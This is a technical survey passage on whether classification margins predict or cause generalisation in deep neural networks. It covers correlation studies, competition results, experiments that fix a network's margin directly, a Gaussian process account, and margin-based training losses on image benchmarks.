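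| Margins used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Spectrally normalised output margin | 0.70 | not computed | not computed |
| Gradient-based input margin | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |

A negative R² means that predicting the average gap for every network would have worked better. Most of the information about the gap therefore comes from the hidden layers. Among three example networks with test accuracies of 55%, 71% and 85%, the most accurate had larger hidden-layer margins but slightly smaller input margins than the least accurate.

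The high scores are partly due to which networks were in the pools. Training errors varied widely, partly because heavy weight decay stopped some networks from fitting the data, and a network that has learned little has a small generalisation gap. The residual networks were also trained in sets of three with identical settings, so nearly every held-out network had a near copy among those used to fit the formula.

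### Ranking 2,187 networks

Several of the same researchers then designed a stricter test. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 2,187 combinations, stopping when its cross-entropy reached 0.01. Including repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained more than 10,000 networks.

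They compared about 40 measures by the Kendall rank correlation τ between each measure and the generalisation gap. τ is the share of pairs of networks in which the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. It runs from −1 to 1 and is about 0 for a measure unrelated to the gap.

A measure can reach a high τ by tracking a single setting. For example, a measure that reflected only a network's depth would reach a τ of 0.362 in this pool. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over all groups and settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average, which they call Ψ.

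| Measure | τ | Pairs in the right order | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.124 | 56% | 0.121 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | 23% | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% | 0.311 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 74% | 0.516 |

The output margin here is the value that the margins of 10% of the training examples fall below. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. Sharpness measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss.

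Larger margins went with smaller generalisation gaps only slightly more often than chance. The margin's score comes almost entirely from depth, where the correlation was 0.76, while the average correlation over the other six settings was 0.015. For dropout it was −0.59, because stronger dropout usually narrowed the gap but tended to go with smaller margins. An appendix prints all the values for the margin with the opposite sign, but the paper's text and its SVHN results support the signs used here.

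The stopping rule may explain part of the weak result. Cross-entropy falls almost exponentially as the raw output margins grow, so networks stopped at the same loss can differ only a little in those margins.

Normalising the margin, as in the theory, did not help in this pool. Dividing the product of spectral norms by the margin, as in the bound, changed τ from −0.559 to −0.570, and dividing the path norm by the margin changed it from 0.370 to 0.374. The norms determined the rankings, and the spectral norms ranked most pairs of networks in the wrong order. In particular, deeper networks had larger products of spectral norms but smaller generalisation gaps.

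### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to averaging results across conditions. They argued that a theory that explains generalisation should make predictions that hold under all the conditions it claims to cover, and that an average can hide conditions in which it always fails.

Dziugaite et al. (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training-set sizes, using ten random seeds for each combination. They then compared pairs of combinations that differed in one respect, and counted how often each measure predicted the wrong direction for the change in error. They made 1.6 million ranking evaluations across 24 measures. Every measure had at least one pair of combinations on which it was wrong every time.

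Judging a measure by one total failure among so many comparisons is harsh, and Dziugaite and colleagues use this standard as a starting point for locating the failures. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but all of them had trouble predicting the effects of changes in width and depth. Width had so little effect on the error that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise. Unless the other comparisons are excluded, a measure gains or loses credit for predicting random differences.

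### The 2020 competition

Entrants to a competition at NeurIPS 2020 designed measures that use a trained network and its training data to predict how well the network generalises. The organisers supplied the networks so that entrants could concentrate on their measures instead of repeating the training (*NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, 2020). The 550 networks were divided into eight tasks, and the networks in each task shared a dataset but had different settings. Entrants could develop their measures on four tasks, and the other four decided the ranking.

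All the networks had almost the same, near-zero training loss. The score was a conditional mutual information. It shows how much ranking two networks by the measure helps predict which has the larger generalisation gap, once some of their settings are known. A perfect measure would score 100.

The winners, Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, combined a measure of how tightly the hidden-layer outputs cluster by class with the network's accuracy on mixed images, which are weighted averages of training images. The combination scored 22.9 on the four deciding tasks. They also computed hidden-layer margins on altered training images instead of the originals. These margins scored 13.9 on mixed images and 9.3 on augmented images, the modified copies that people often add to training data. The results varied greatly between tasks. Margins on mixed images scored 47.3 on one SVHN task but 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST,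 a dataset of clothing pictures.

### Input margins in the directions that matter

Ordinary input margins had predicted generalisation poorly, and *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel) suggests a reason. The nearest point at which a network changes its prediction often lies in a direction in which real images never vary. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. A network may be easy to fool by changing those pixels, but that doesn't affect its accuracy on ordinary digits.

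Mouton and colleagues therefore search for the boundary only in the directions in which the training images vary most. They find these with principal component analysis, which gives the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. They keep only the first three to eight directions, depending on the dataset, although a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. They choose the number by a standard rule, based on where the curve of explained variance bends.

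The constrained distance formula still divides the score gap by the length of the gradient difference, but uses only the part of that difference in the retained directions. In the earlier example, the two wrong classes were 6 and 8 points behind, at distances of 0.5 and 0.2. If the retained parts have lengths 1.5 and 0.8, the distances become 4 and 10, so the first class is now closer.

Because the scores are not linear, the method takes a quarter of the estimated step, recomputes the gradients at the new point and repeats until the distance converges. After each step it clips the image to the range of values in the dataset.

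For each task, the table gives τ between the mean margin on up to 5,000 training images and test accuracy. Positive values mean that networks with larger margins tended to be more accurate.

| Dataset | Constrained input margin | Ordinary input margin | First hidden layer | All hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
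| CINIC-10, without | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Pets | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

In the preprint *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), Mouton and colleagues found that the constrained margin did best on six of the eight tasks. Its competition score averaged 27.0 on the four deciding tasks, beating the winning entry. The researchers did not use those four tasks to develop the method.

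The improvement appears to come from the choice of directions. In the preprint's CIFAR-10 task, margins predicted test accuracy less well when measured in later components, and eventually larger margins went with lower accuracy. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) also compares the leading components with randomly selected ones, which did much worse on both tasks it examined.

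On CIFAR-10, margin is clearly related to accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among networks with six, but the relationship differs between the two depths. Constrained margins are therefore unreliable for comparing a shallow network with a deep one.

### Margins during a single training run

Zhu and colleagues followed individual networks through training instead of comparing finished ones. They trained networks with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly permuted. Test error fell for about ten epochs, then rose as the networks fitted the wrong labels. To see whether they could predict this rise from the training margins, they divided the output margins by an estimate of the product of the layers' spectral norms.

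With 50 channels per layer (92,610 parameters), the margins did indicate overfitting. Small margins grew throughout training, but large margins grew until about the tenth epoch and then shrank. The fraction of training examples with a normalised margin below 9.8 was therefore lowest at about the time the test error was lowest. The large margins probably shrank because a small network can fit the difficult examples only by reducing its margins on easy ones.

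With 400 channels (about 5.8 million parameters), the test error followed a similar curve, but the whole margin distribution kept improving. Anyone who judged the network by its margins would have kept training while its test error rose. Breiman had also found better margins with worse test error in boosting.

Whether the warning appears depends on the network's size relative to the difficulty of the data. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and on mini-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, again with 10% of the labels corrupted.

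| Network | Parameters | Dataset | Large margins eventually shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 channels | 92,610 | CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| 100 channels | 365,210 | CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| 400 channels | 5.8 million | CIFAR-10 | No |
| 400 channels | 5.8 million | CIFAR-100 | Yes |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | CIFAR-100 | No |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | mini-ImageNet | Yes |

Even in the 400-channel network, the margin that 95% of the training examples fall below tracked the test error, and its inverse dipped at both of the error's low points. But the useful threshold differs from case to case. Zhu and colleagues chose 9.8 because the correlation with the test error peaked there. Someone who wanted to use margins to decide when to stop training would need held-out data to find the threshold, and could then watch the held-out error instead. More accurate estimates of the spectral norms made the warning appear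 in somewhat larger networks, but it still disappeared as the networks grew.

### What a correlation can show

Ψ rules out confounding by the settings it holds fixed, but not by the one it varies. If a higher learning rate enlarged the margins and, for an unrelated reason, lowered the test error, then margins would perfectly predict test error across networks that differ only in learning rate. Enlarging the margins in another way would still not lower the error.

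Jiang and colleagues also used a mutual-information test that holds up to two of the seven settings fixed at a time. The inverse margin scored 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.054 for the best sharpness measure and less than 0.001 for random numbers. Holding all seven fixed would have left no differences between the networks to explain.

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support-vector machine to illustrate how a measure can predict error well under normal training but fail when someone changes the measure directly. One error bound for this classifier contains the length of the learned weight vector, which is the inverse of the margin. Doubling the vector after training doubles the bound but leaves the predictions unchanged. The length is informative only because the training rule picks the shortest vector that fits the data.

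Margins may affect generalisation even if the two are only weakly correlated. Training with cross-entropy enlarges the margins of every network in a pool, so the remaining differences may be too small to matter. The correlations are mainly useful for choosing which kind of margin to test experimentally, and on this evidence hidden-layer and constrained input margins are better candidates than the raw output margin.

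### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures depend too much on details of training that barely affect the error. They trained ResNet-50, a large residual network, on Fashion-MNIST and computed the path norm divided by the margin, the inverse of a normalised margin. Under gradient descent with momentum, the path norm was about 10⁵ for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. These differences remained after dividing by the margin, even though the test error hardly changed.

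After the network had fitted the training data, the ratio also depended on the optimiser, drifting down with momentum and rising with Adam. This is less surprising because each optimiser favours a margin relative to its own measure of the weights' size. Zhang and Louis likewise suggest that changing the optimiser or learning rate shifts the implicit bias. They also prove that, in networks whose predictions do not depend on the scale of the weights, two training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step while norm-based measures differ by orders of magnitude.

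Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested how well various measures, including the inverse output margin, predict generalisation on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They used three kinds of convolutional network and varied settings such as the optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Measures that predicted well on clean images did not reliably do so on corrupted ones. Measures of sharpness and of the gradient with respect to the input were among the best individual predictors on corrupted images, but no family of measures was reliable throughout.

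*Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) measured hidden-layer margins in detectors for spliced images, in which part of one picture has been pasted into another. Across 20 domains, margins correlated clearly with the generalisation gap in the first and last layers but not in the layers between, so which layers are useful may depend on the task.

All the networks in the large comparisons were convolutional, and there is much less evidence on transformers. For GPT-2, a small language model, *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that sharpness was not a reliable indicator of generalisation. With the optimiser AdamW, sharper solutions even tended to have smaller gaps between training and test loss. This result concerns sharpness rather than margins, but it suggests that rankings of measures from convolutional networks may not apply to transformers.

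*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) measures margins in transformers. For each block of a trained network, it fits a linear map from the block's output to the network's final scores, then computes the average margin of the mapped scores. Networks trained with Muon and with Adam can then be compared block by block. But the margins come from validation examples, so they cannot show whether margins on the training data predict how the networks behave on held-out data.

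## Experiments that set a network's margin directly

To test whether larger margins cause better generalisation, an experimenter has to change the margins while keeping everything else the same. This is hard in a deep network because the normalised margin depends on the scores, the weights and the inputs together. Farhang and colleagues found a way to do this in 2022, and used it to look for cases in which the margin explains test accuracy and cases in which it does not.

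### Fixing each part of the normalised margin

The Frobenius-normalised margin is the output margin multiplied by one factor for the input and one for each layer. The method controls each part separately:

1. Before training, rescale every input to length √k₀, where k₀ is the number of input values. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its length becomes 28.
2. Train with a squared loss whose target is the desired margin m. With two classes, the loss is the sum of (f(x) − m·y)² over the training examples, where f(x) is the network's score and the label y is +1 or −1. With ten classes, the target score is m for the correct class and 0 for the others.
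3. After every update, rescale each layer's weight matrix to a Frobenius norm of √k_i, where k_i is the number of units in that layer.

Steps 1 and 3 make every factor equal to 1, so the normalised margin equals the output margin. When the squared loss reaches zero, that margin is exactly m on every training example. Cross-entropy would not work here because it always rewards higher scores, while the squared loss penalises a score above m as much as one below it. The experimenter can also give each example its own target to set the whole margin distribution.

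The method controls the spectrally normalised margin only loosely, since matrices with equal Frobenius norms can have very different spectral norms.

### Large margins without good generalisation

Farhang and colleagues first repeated the 2017 comparison of true and random labels, using five-layer networks with 5,000 units per layer and 1,000 MNIST images. They left the weights unconstrained and set a target margin of 1 for the true labels and 10 for the random ones. As in 2017, the network trained on random labels had larger raw margins but smaller spectrally normalised margins.

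They then rescaled the weights after every update and raised the target for the random labels to 100. The network trained on random labels now had larger spectrally normalised margins than the network trained on true labels, but its test accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. The network trained on true labels reached 81%.

The reversal is consistent with the spectral bound, but it shows that the bound guarantees little here. No classifier can predict random labels for ten classes with an error below 90%, so a valid bound for the first network must be at least 0.9. The bound for the second network is higher because its margins are smaller, yet its actual error was only 19%.

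The two networks in this test learned from different labels. A second experiment removed most of that difference by training two-layer networks on the same 500 correctly labelled images with the same target margin. One of them was also trained to fit 1,000 more images with random labels. The two networks had almost the same distribution of Frobenius-normalised margins on the 500 shared images, but test accuracy was 81% for the network trained without random labels and 35% for the one trained with them.

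This is a stronger objection to margins as a complete explanation. A uniform bound also applies to the network spoiled with random labels, so a bound that uses only the Frobenius-normalised margins on those 500 images cannot guarantee an error below 65% for either network.

### Sampled and trained networks

Networks with equal margins can also differ in test accuracy depending on how their weights were found. Farhang and colleagues drew random weights for a seven-layer network until it correctly classified five MNIST images of two digits. They then trained a second network by gradient descent to reproduce the first one's scores on those images, which it did to within 0.03%, so the normalised margins were practically identical. They repeated this for 1,000 pairs of networks at each of several widths, and at some widths the average test accuracies of the two kinds of network differed significantly.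 Other pairs of digits, and photographs of dogs and ships, gave similar results.

Sampling random networks until one fits the training set is practical only when the set is tiny. If each prediction were a coin toss, a random network would fit five images once in 32 tries on average, and 32 images once in about four billion.

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) found that randomly sampled networks do about as well on new data as trained ones when there are few training examples. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced part of that result to the starting weights. Its experiments used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks for each method. With the large starting weights of the earlier study, trained networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy and sampled ones 82.8%. With the smaller, standard starting weights, trained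 networks reached 96.3%, while sampled ones did not improve.

Large starting weights produce large scores, so the loss and its gradients become tiny as soon as the network fits the data. Training then nearly stops while the margins are still small. Peleg and Hein estimated the input margin by dividing the score gap by the steepest slope of the network they could find on the data. Widening trained networks raised both this margin and their accuracy, but widening sampled networks raised the margin only slightly and left accuracy unchanged.

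Margins did not account for the whole difference. After one pass through the data, the trained networks had margins similar to those of the sampled networks but were still more accurate. At a fixed margin, wider sampled networks looked better when Peleg and Hein normalised the margins by the Frobenius norms, and worse when they normalised by the steepest slope.

The difference between sampled and trained networks may shrink with more data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used a counting method from statistical physics to estimate how well a typical network that fits its training data does on new data. All the networks' weights were +1 or −1, which made the count feasible for up to 600 images.

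| MNIST training images | Typical network that fits them | Trained by gradient descent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Other networks and a second dataset mostly showed the same trend, although a few differences widened again between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues did not control the margins, so larger margins may explain some of the remaining advantage. Their results still suggest that experiments with five images exaggerate how much the search method matters.

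### Margins in ordinary training

Random labels and random sampling are unusual ways to obtain a network, so Farhang and colleagues also trained two-layer networks in the ordinary way, on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images. They varied the normalised margin in three ways: changing the scale of the starting weights with the target margin fixed at 1, changing the target margin with the starting scale fixed, and using the full method with rescaled weights. Test accuracy rose with the normalised margin in all three cases. When they plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, the three curves nearly coincided.

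Part of that agreement follows from algebra. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying both starting weight matrices by s multiplies every score by s². The squared loss for a target of 1 is then

(s²f(x) − y)² = s⁴ (f(x) − y/s²)²

Training the enlarged network towards a margin of 1 is therefore the same, apart from the learning rate, as training the original network towards a margin of 1/s². For example, tripling the starting weights has the same effect as dividing the target margin by 9. If the starting scale multiplies both layers, the first two curves must coincide whether or not margins affect accuracy.

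The third curve is more informative because the weights there keep a fixed size and only the target changes. It supports a causal effect of the normalised margin when the labels are correct and the training is ordinary. But a larger target also forces the weights to turn further from their starting direction, which changes the network's features more, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this change from that of the margin. The evidence also comes from small, fully connected networks and 1,000 images of an easy dataset.

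### The Gaussian process account

Farhang and colleagues explain both kinds of result with a model of very wide networks. They draw the weights of an L-layer network from a normal distribution with scale σ. As the layers become infinitely wide, the network becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose scores on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The scores on two inputs are more strongly correlated when the inputs point in similar directions, and every hidden layer strengthens the correlation. Two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer.

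Now keep only the random functions that give each training input a score of exactly m times its label. On a new input, the scores of these functions have

mean = m·C₁ and standard deviation = σ^L·√C₂

C₁ and C₂ depend on the inputs, the training labels and the depth, but not on m or σ. The functions share the same mean and differ only in the random part. Only the mean grows with m, so for fixed data and depth, its size relative to the random part depends on m/σ^L, the normalised margin in this model.

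For a new input where C₁ equals √C₂, only 54% of the functions agree with the sign of the mean at a normalised margin of 0.1, so a single function's prediction is almost random. Agreement rises to 84% at a margin of 1 and 99.9% at a margin of 3. Larger margins bring almost no further benefit, and they cannot help if C₁ has the wrong sign.

This also fits the negative results. Functions with large margins and terrible predictions exist, but they are very unlikely under random weights, and fitting 1,000 wrong labels deliberately selects one of them. With random labels, C₁ is meaningless, so a large margin only makes the network settle on a meaningless answer. The model explains the sampled and trained pairs less well, because if gradient descent picked functions from the same distribution as random sampling, the two kinds of network would do equally well on average.

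The model also predicts that an average of 100 networks with a margin of 0.1 will match one network with a margin of 1. Averaging the scores of N independent functions leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √N, which has the same effect as multiplying the margin by √N.

To test this, Farhang and colleagues trained five-layer networks to tell even digits from odd, with target margins from 0.001 to 10. Accuracy rose with both the margin and the number of networks averaged. A single network with a large margin did as well as an average of many with small margins, and the curves closely resembled those of the Gaussian process. Bernstein, Farhang and Yue (2021), in *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine*, had already found that one network trained to a large margin closely matched the majority vote of 501 networks with small margins, and that both did better than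 a typical small-margin network on its own.

The check confirms that small-margin networks share a useful signal and differ by noise that averaging removes, which is also how Breiman explained the success of bagging. It does not favour the Gaussian process over other models with a shared signal and independent noise, since they all make similar predictions. The account also matters for people who measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks, because networks with large margins will agree even on inputs where their shared answer is wrong.

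### Larger networks and other interventions

The closest larger-scale counterpart comes from research on how much networks change their features during training. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) divided each network's output by a constant before computing the loss. With a squared loss and a target of 1, the undivided output has to reach the constant, so the constant acts like a target margin. They varied the constant from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ in fully connected and convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and vision transformers, and tuned the learning rate separately for each value.

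When training lasted long enough, accuracy rose with the constant and then levelled off. This resembles the Gaussian process curve, but the cause is probably different. Atanasov and colleagues subtracted an untrained copy of each network from its output, which removes the random function present at the start, so the gain more likely comes from better features. Their setting also differs from that of margin bounds, because every training step used fresh data and the weights were free to grow. They note that earlier studies with a fixed training set found lower accuracy at large values of the constant.

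Other researchers have controlled the size of the weights without setting a margin. *Omnigrok* (2022) studied networks that generalise only long after they fit their training data. It reduced the starting scale of transformers on small arithmetic-like tasks and held the weight norm constant, and test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) limits how far a change of input can move a transformer's scores. A transformer with a limit of 10 trained stably but reached only 21.2% accuracy, and matching the unconstrained baseline raised the guaranteed limit to 10²⁶⁴. Dividing a margin by so large a number would be pointless, so constraining the weights is not enough to carry the method of 2022 over to transformers.

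*Neural Expansion* (October 2026) changed distances in the input space instead. It measures how far an image can move in a given direction before the network's prediction changes. The smallest such distance over all directions is the input margin. One group of networks was trained with an extra loss that rewarded the correct label on altered training images, and another with a loss that rewarded confident wrong answers on them.

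| Network | Extra loss | Test accuracy | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | None | 87.4% | 1.87 |
| | Correct label | 89.0% | 1.94 |
| | Wrong answer | 75.2% | 1.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | None | 85.3% | 2.01 |
| | Correct label | 86.4% | 2.04 |
| | Wrong answer | 77.9% | 1.49 |

Accuracy rose and fell with distance in both datasets, across three random seeds. But the extra losses do more than change distances. Rewarding the correct label on altered images is a form of data augmentation, and rewarding wrong answers teaches the network mistakes that may carry over to similar test images. The large falls in accuracy are therefore weak evidence about margins. The gains in accuracy are small and came with increases in mean distance of only about 4% and 2%.

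In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) set a margin in language models for a different purpose, to reduce output changes caused by rounding differences. These changes can occur when the two highest-scoring next tokens (words or pieces of words) are almost tied, so the researchers fine-tuned small models with a penalty whenever the gap between the two scores was below a target. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the penalty reduced such changes by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and larger targets lowered it more.

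This is weak evidence about the margin bounds, because the penalty widens the gap between the model's top two tokens whether or not the top one is correct, and the scores are not normalised. An earlier version of the penalty used the correct token's margin over the highest-scoring other token. It reduced the median gap between the top two tokens from 1.125 to 0.625, because it often raised the score of a low-ranked correct token until it nearly tied with the top token.

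## Losses that enforce a margin on standard image benchmarks

Farhang and colleagues could set a network's margin exactly, but only in small networks on easy data. More commonly, researchers add a margin term to the training loss of a standard network and compare its test accuracy with that of the same network trained with cross-entropy. Any difference may come from the margins, some other effect of the new loss, or unequal tuning.

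### Hinge loss on the scores

The simplest margin-promoting loss comes from the support-vector machine. For a required margin θ,

hinge loss = max(0, θ − output margin)

With θ = 1, an example with an output margin of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6. One with a margin of 1.5 has a loss of 0, so it no longer influences the weights.

Cross-entropy contains a softer version of the same idea. It equals ln(1 + e^−u), where u is the correct class's score minus the logarithm of the sum of e^f_j over the wrong classes j. When one wrong class scores much higher than the others, that logarithm is close to that class's score, so u is close to the output margin. For scores of 5, 3.5 and −1, with the first class correct, the output margin is 1.5, u is 1.49 and the loss is 0.20. Takumi Kobayashi analysed this built-in margin and proposed a penalty on the scores to enlarge it. Guo and Zhang report that the penalty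 improved test accuracy. *MCEL* (2026) adds a margin to cross-entropy to help networks with low-precision weights tolerate bit errors.

Szymanski, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of the optimisation of the margin distribution on generalisation*, point out that a deep network can satisfy the hinge loss just by scaling up the features that enter its last layer, without changing any prediction. They also trained support-vector machines on pictures of toys while varying a parameter that determined the features. As the parameter increased, the largest possible margin rose steadily, but the test error fell and then rose again. Margins from different sets of features are not comparable, and neither are voting margins from different base classes.

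Support-vector machines avoid the scaling problem by penalising the length of the weight vector, and deep networks usually use weight decay for the same purpose. Weinstein, Fine and Hel-Or (2021), in *Pairwise Margin Maximization for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that weight decay is generally not the best choice with more than two classes. The geometry of the last layer suggests why. The distance from a feature vector to the boundary between classes y and j is the score gap divided by the length of w_y − w_j, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, but weight decay penalises the length of each vector separately.

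In two direct comparisons, the hinge loss did no better than cross-entropy. Elsayed and colleagues combined it with a little cross-entropy and got 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, against 99.4% for cross-entropy alone. In *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution*, Lyu, Wang and Zhou (2018) got 98.95% with the hinge loss and 99.09% with cross-entropy on MNIST, and 71.2% and 72.2% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 difference is smaller than the ±1.3-point spread of the cross-entropy result.

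### Distances at several layers

The loss of Elsayed and colleagues uses estimated distances to the decision boundary, which do not change when the scores are rescaled. Let d_j be the first-order estimate of the distance to a tie with wrong class j, with a minus sign if class j already has the higher score. At each chosen layer, the loss for one example is

layer loss = max over j ≠ y of max(0, θ − d_j)

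The full loss is the sum of these terms over the layers plus a small multiple of the cross-entropy. If an example is correctly classified and lies 0.5 and 0.2 from its decision boundaries with two wrong classes, and θ = 0.3, only the second class contributes, with a loss of 0.1. If the example lies 0.2 on the wrong side of a boundary, the loss is 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues summed over the wrong classes instead of taking the maximum.

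Each distance is a score gap divided by the length of a gradient. Improving the whole ratio would require differentiating the gradient again, which takes a lot of computation, so the method treats the gradient's length as a constant during each update. With this shortcut, training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy. However, an update can then increase the estimated distance only by widening the score gap, and part of that gain is lost if the gradient grows too. On MNIST, accuracy differed little with and without the shortcut.

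Their CIFAR-10 thresholds were between 5,000 and 20,000, but the average estimated distance at the input was only about 100 on test images. Few examples can have come near the threshold at that layer, so the loss rewarded extra distance on nearly every example instead of enforcing a minimum. Guo and Zhang warn that rewarding the plain average distance lets examples far from the boundary dominate and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. They recommend giving more weight to small distances.

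The average distance at the input was about 70 with cross-entropy, so the new loss increased it by roughly 40%. The networks in this comparison were trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, and their accuracy was about 90% with either loss.

### Full, scarce and mislabelled data

The size of the gain depended on the training data.

| Training data | Cross-entropy | Gain from the layer-wise loss (points) | Distance measures that did better |
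|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all images | 99.4% | 0 | none |
| CIFAR-10, all images | about 90% | about 0 | none |
| ImageNet, all images | 78% | 0 | none |
| MNIST, 68 images | | about 3.7 | largest change |
| CIFAR-10, 1% or 5% of images | | 2.5 | sum of changes |
| MNIST, 80% of labels wrong | 93.9% | 2.5 | Euclidean |
| CIFAR-10, up to 80% of labels wrong | | 4 to 10 | largest change, Euclidean |

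The last column lists the measures that Elsayed and colleagues single out for each result. "Largest change" is the largest change a disturbance makes to any one value, and "sum of changes" is the sum of the absolute changes. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 80% of the MNIST labels wrong, the right label is still the most common one for each digit, because the wrong labels are spread over nine other classes.

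The margin loss gave no gain over cross-entropy on any of the three datasets when the training data was full and correctly labelled. Its gains with scarce or mislabelled data are harder to judge because it had more chances to do well. On MNIST it had six versions, combining three distance measures with two choices of layers, and each had two possible thresholds, while cross-entropy had one version. No distance measure did best throughout, and on mislabelled MNIST the largest-change version was slightly worse than cross-entropy.

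Elsayed and colleagues also reported no repeat runs, and they used the same random sample of 68 MNIST images for every model. When Lyu and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on 5% of CIFAR-10, accuracy varied by ±1.9 to ±4.9 points, depending on the other settings. They used a different network, but a single 2.5-point gain at that sample size could easily be due to chance.

Elsayed and colleagues chose the settings using a validation set of 5,000 labelled MNIST images, about 73 times as many as the 68 they trained on. Someone with only 68 labelled images could not tune the method this way.

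The gains of 4 to 10 points on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images are the hardest to attribute to chance, but larger margins may not be the cause. Elsayed and colleagues capped the loss to keep training stable when the gradients were small. An example whose loss reaches the cap contributes no gradient, so badly misclassified examples, such as those with wrong labels, stop influencing training. They did not test the effect of the cap separately.

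Applying the loss only at the input gave worse results in every task than applying it at all layers. This agrees with the measurements in which hidden-layer margins predicted the generalisation gap much better than input margins.

Elsayed and colleagues saw larger improvements in adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand small image changes designed to cause an error. Their main attacks moved every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, in one step or several. On ImageNet, accuracy under the single-step attack was 44% with the margin loss and 33% with cross-entropy. On MNIST, under a multi-step attack computed on a separate network, the corresponding figures were 90% and 67%. These attacks are weak by current standards, and they can fail simply because large score gaps make the loss gradient tiny.

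### Shaping the whole distribution

The loss of Lyu and colleagues aims for similar margins on all examples. It sets a lower limit a and an upper limit b for the output margin m:

- if m is below a, the loss is (1 − m/a)²
- if m is between a and b, the loss is 0
- if m is above b, the loss is η(m/b − 1)²

The constant η determines how heavily the loss penalises very large margins. With a = 4, b = 8 and η = 1, margins of 2 and 12 both have a loss of 0.25.

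The design follows from a bound whose complexity term is proportional to (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), where λ is the standard deviation of the margins divided by their mean. Doubling all the scores leaves λ unchanged, so the bound avoids the scaling problem of the raw output margin. The rest of the complexity term measures how strongly noise at one layer affects the later ones.

Lyu and colleagues tested the loss on AlexNet, with and without dropout and batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside the network over each batch. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

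| Training data | Dropout | Batch normalisation | Cross-entropy | Margin-distribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | Yes | 85.8 ± 0.2 | 87.6 ± 0.2 |
| All | No | Yes | 81.5 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.2 |
| All | Yes | No | 83.5 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 0.3 |
| All | No | No | 72.2 ± 1.3 | 76.8 ± 1.3 |
| 5% | Yes | No | 50.7 ± 3.7 | 58.7 ± 1.3 |
| 5% | No | No | 36.3 ± 4.9 | 47.1 ± 3.9 |

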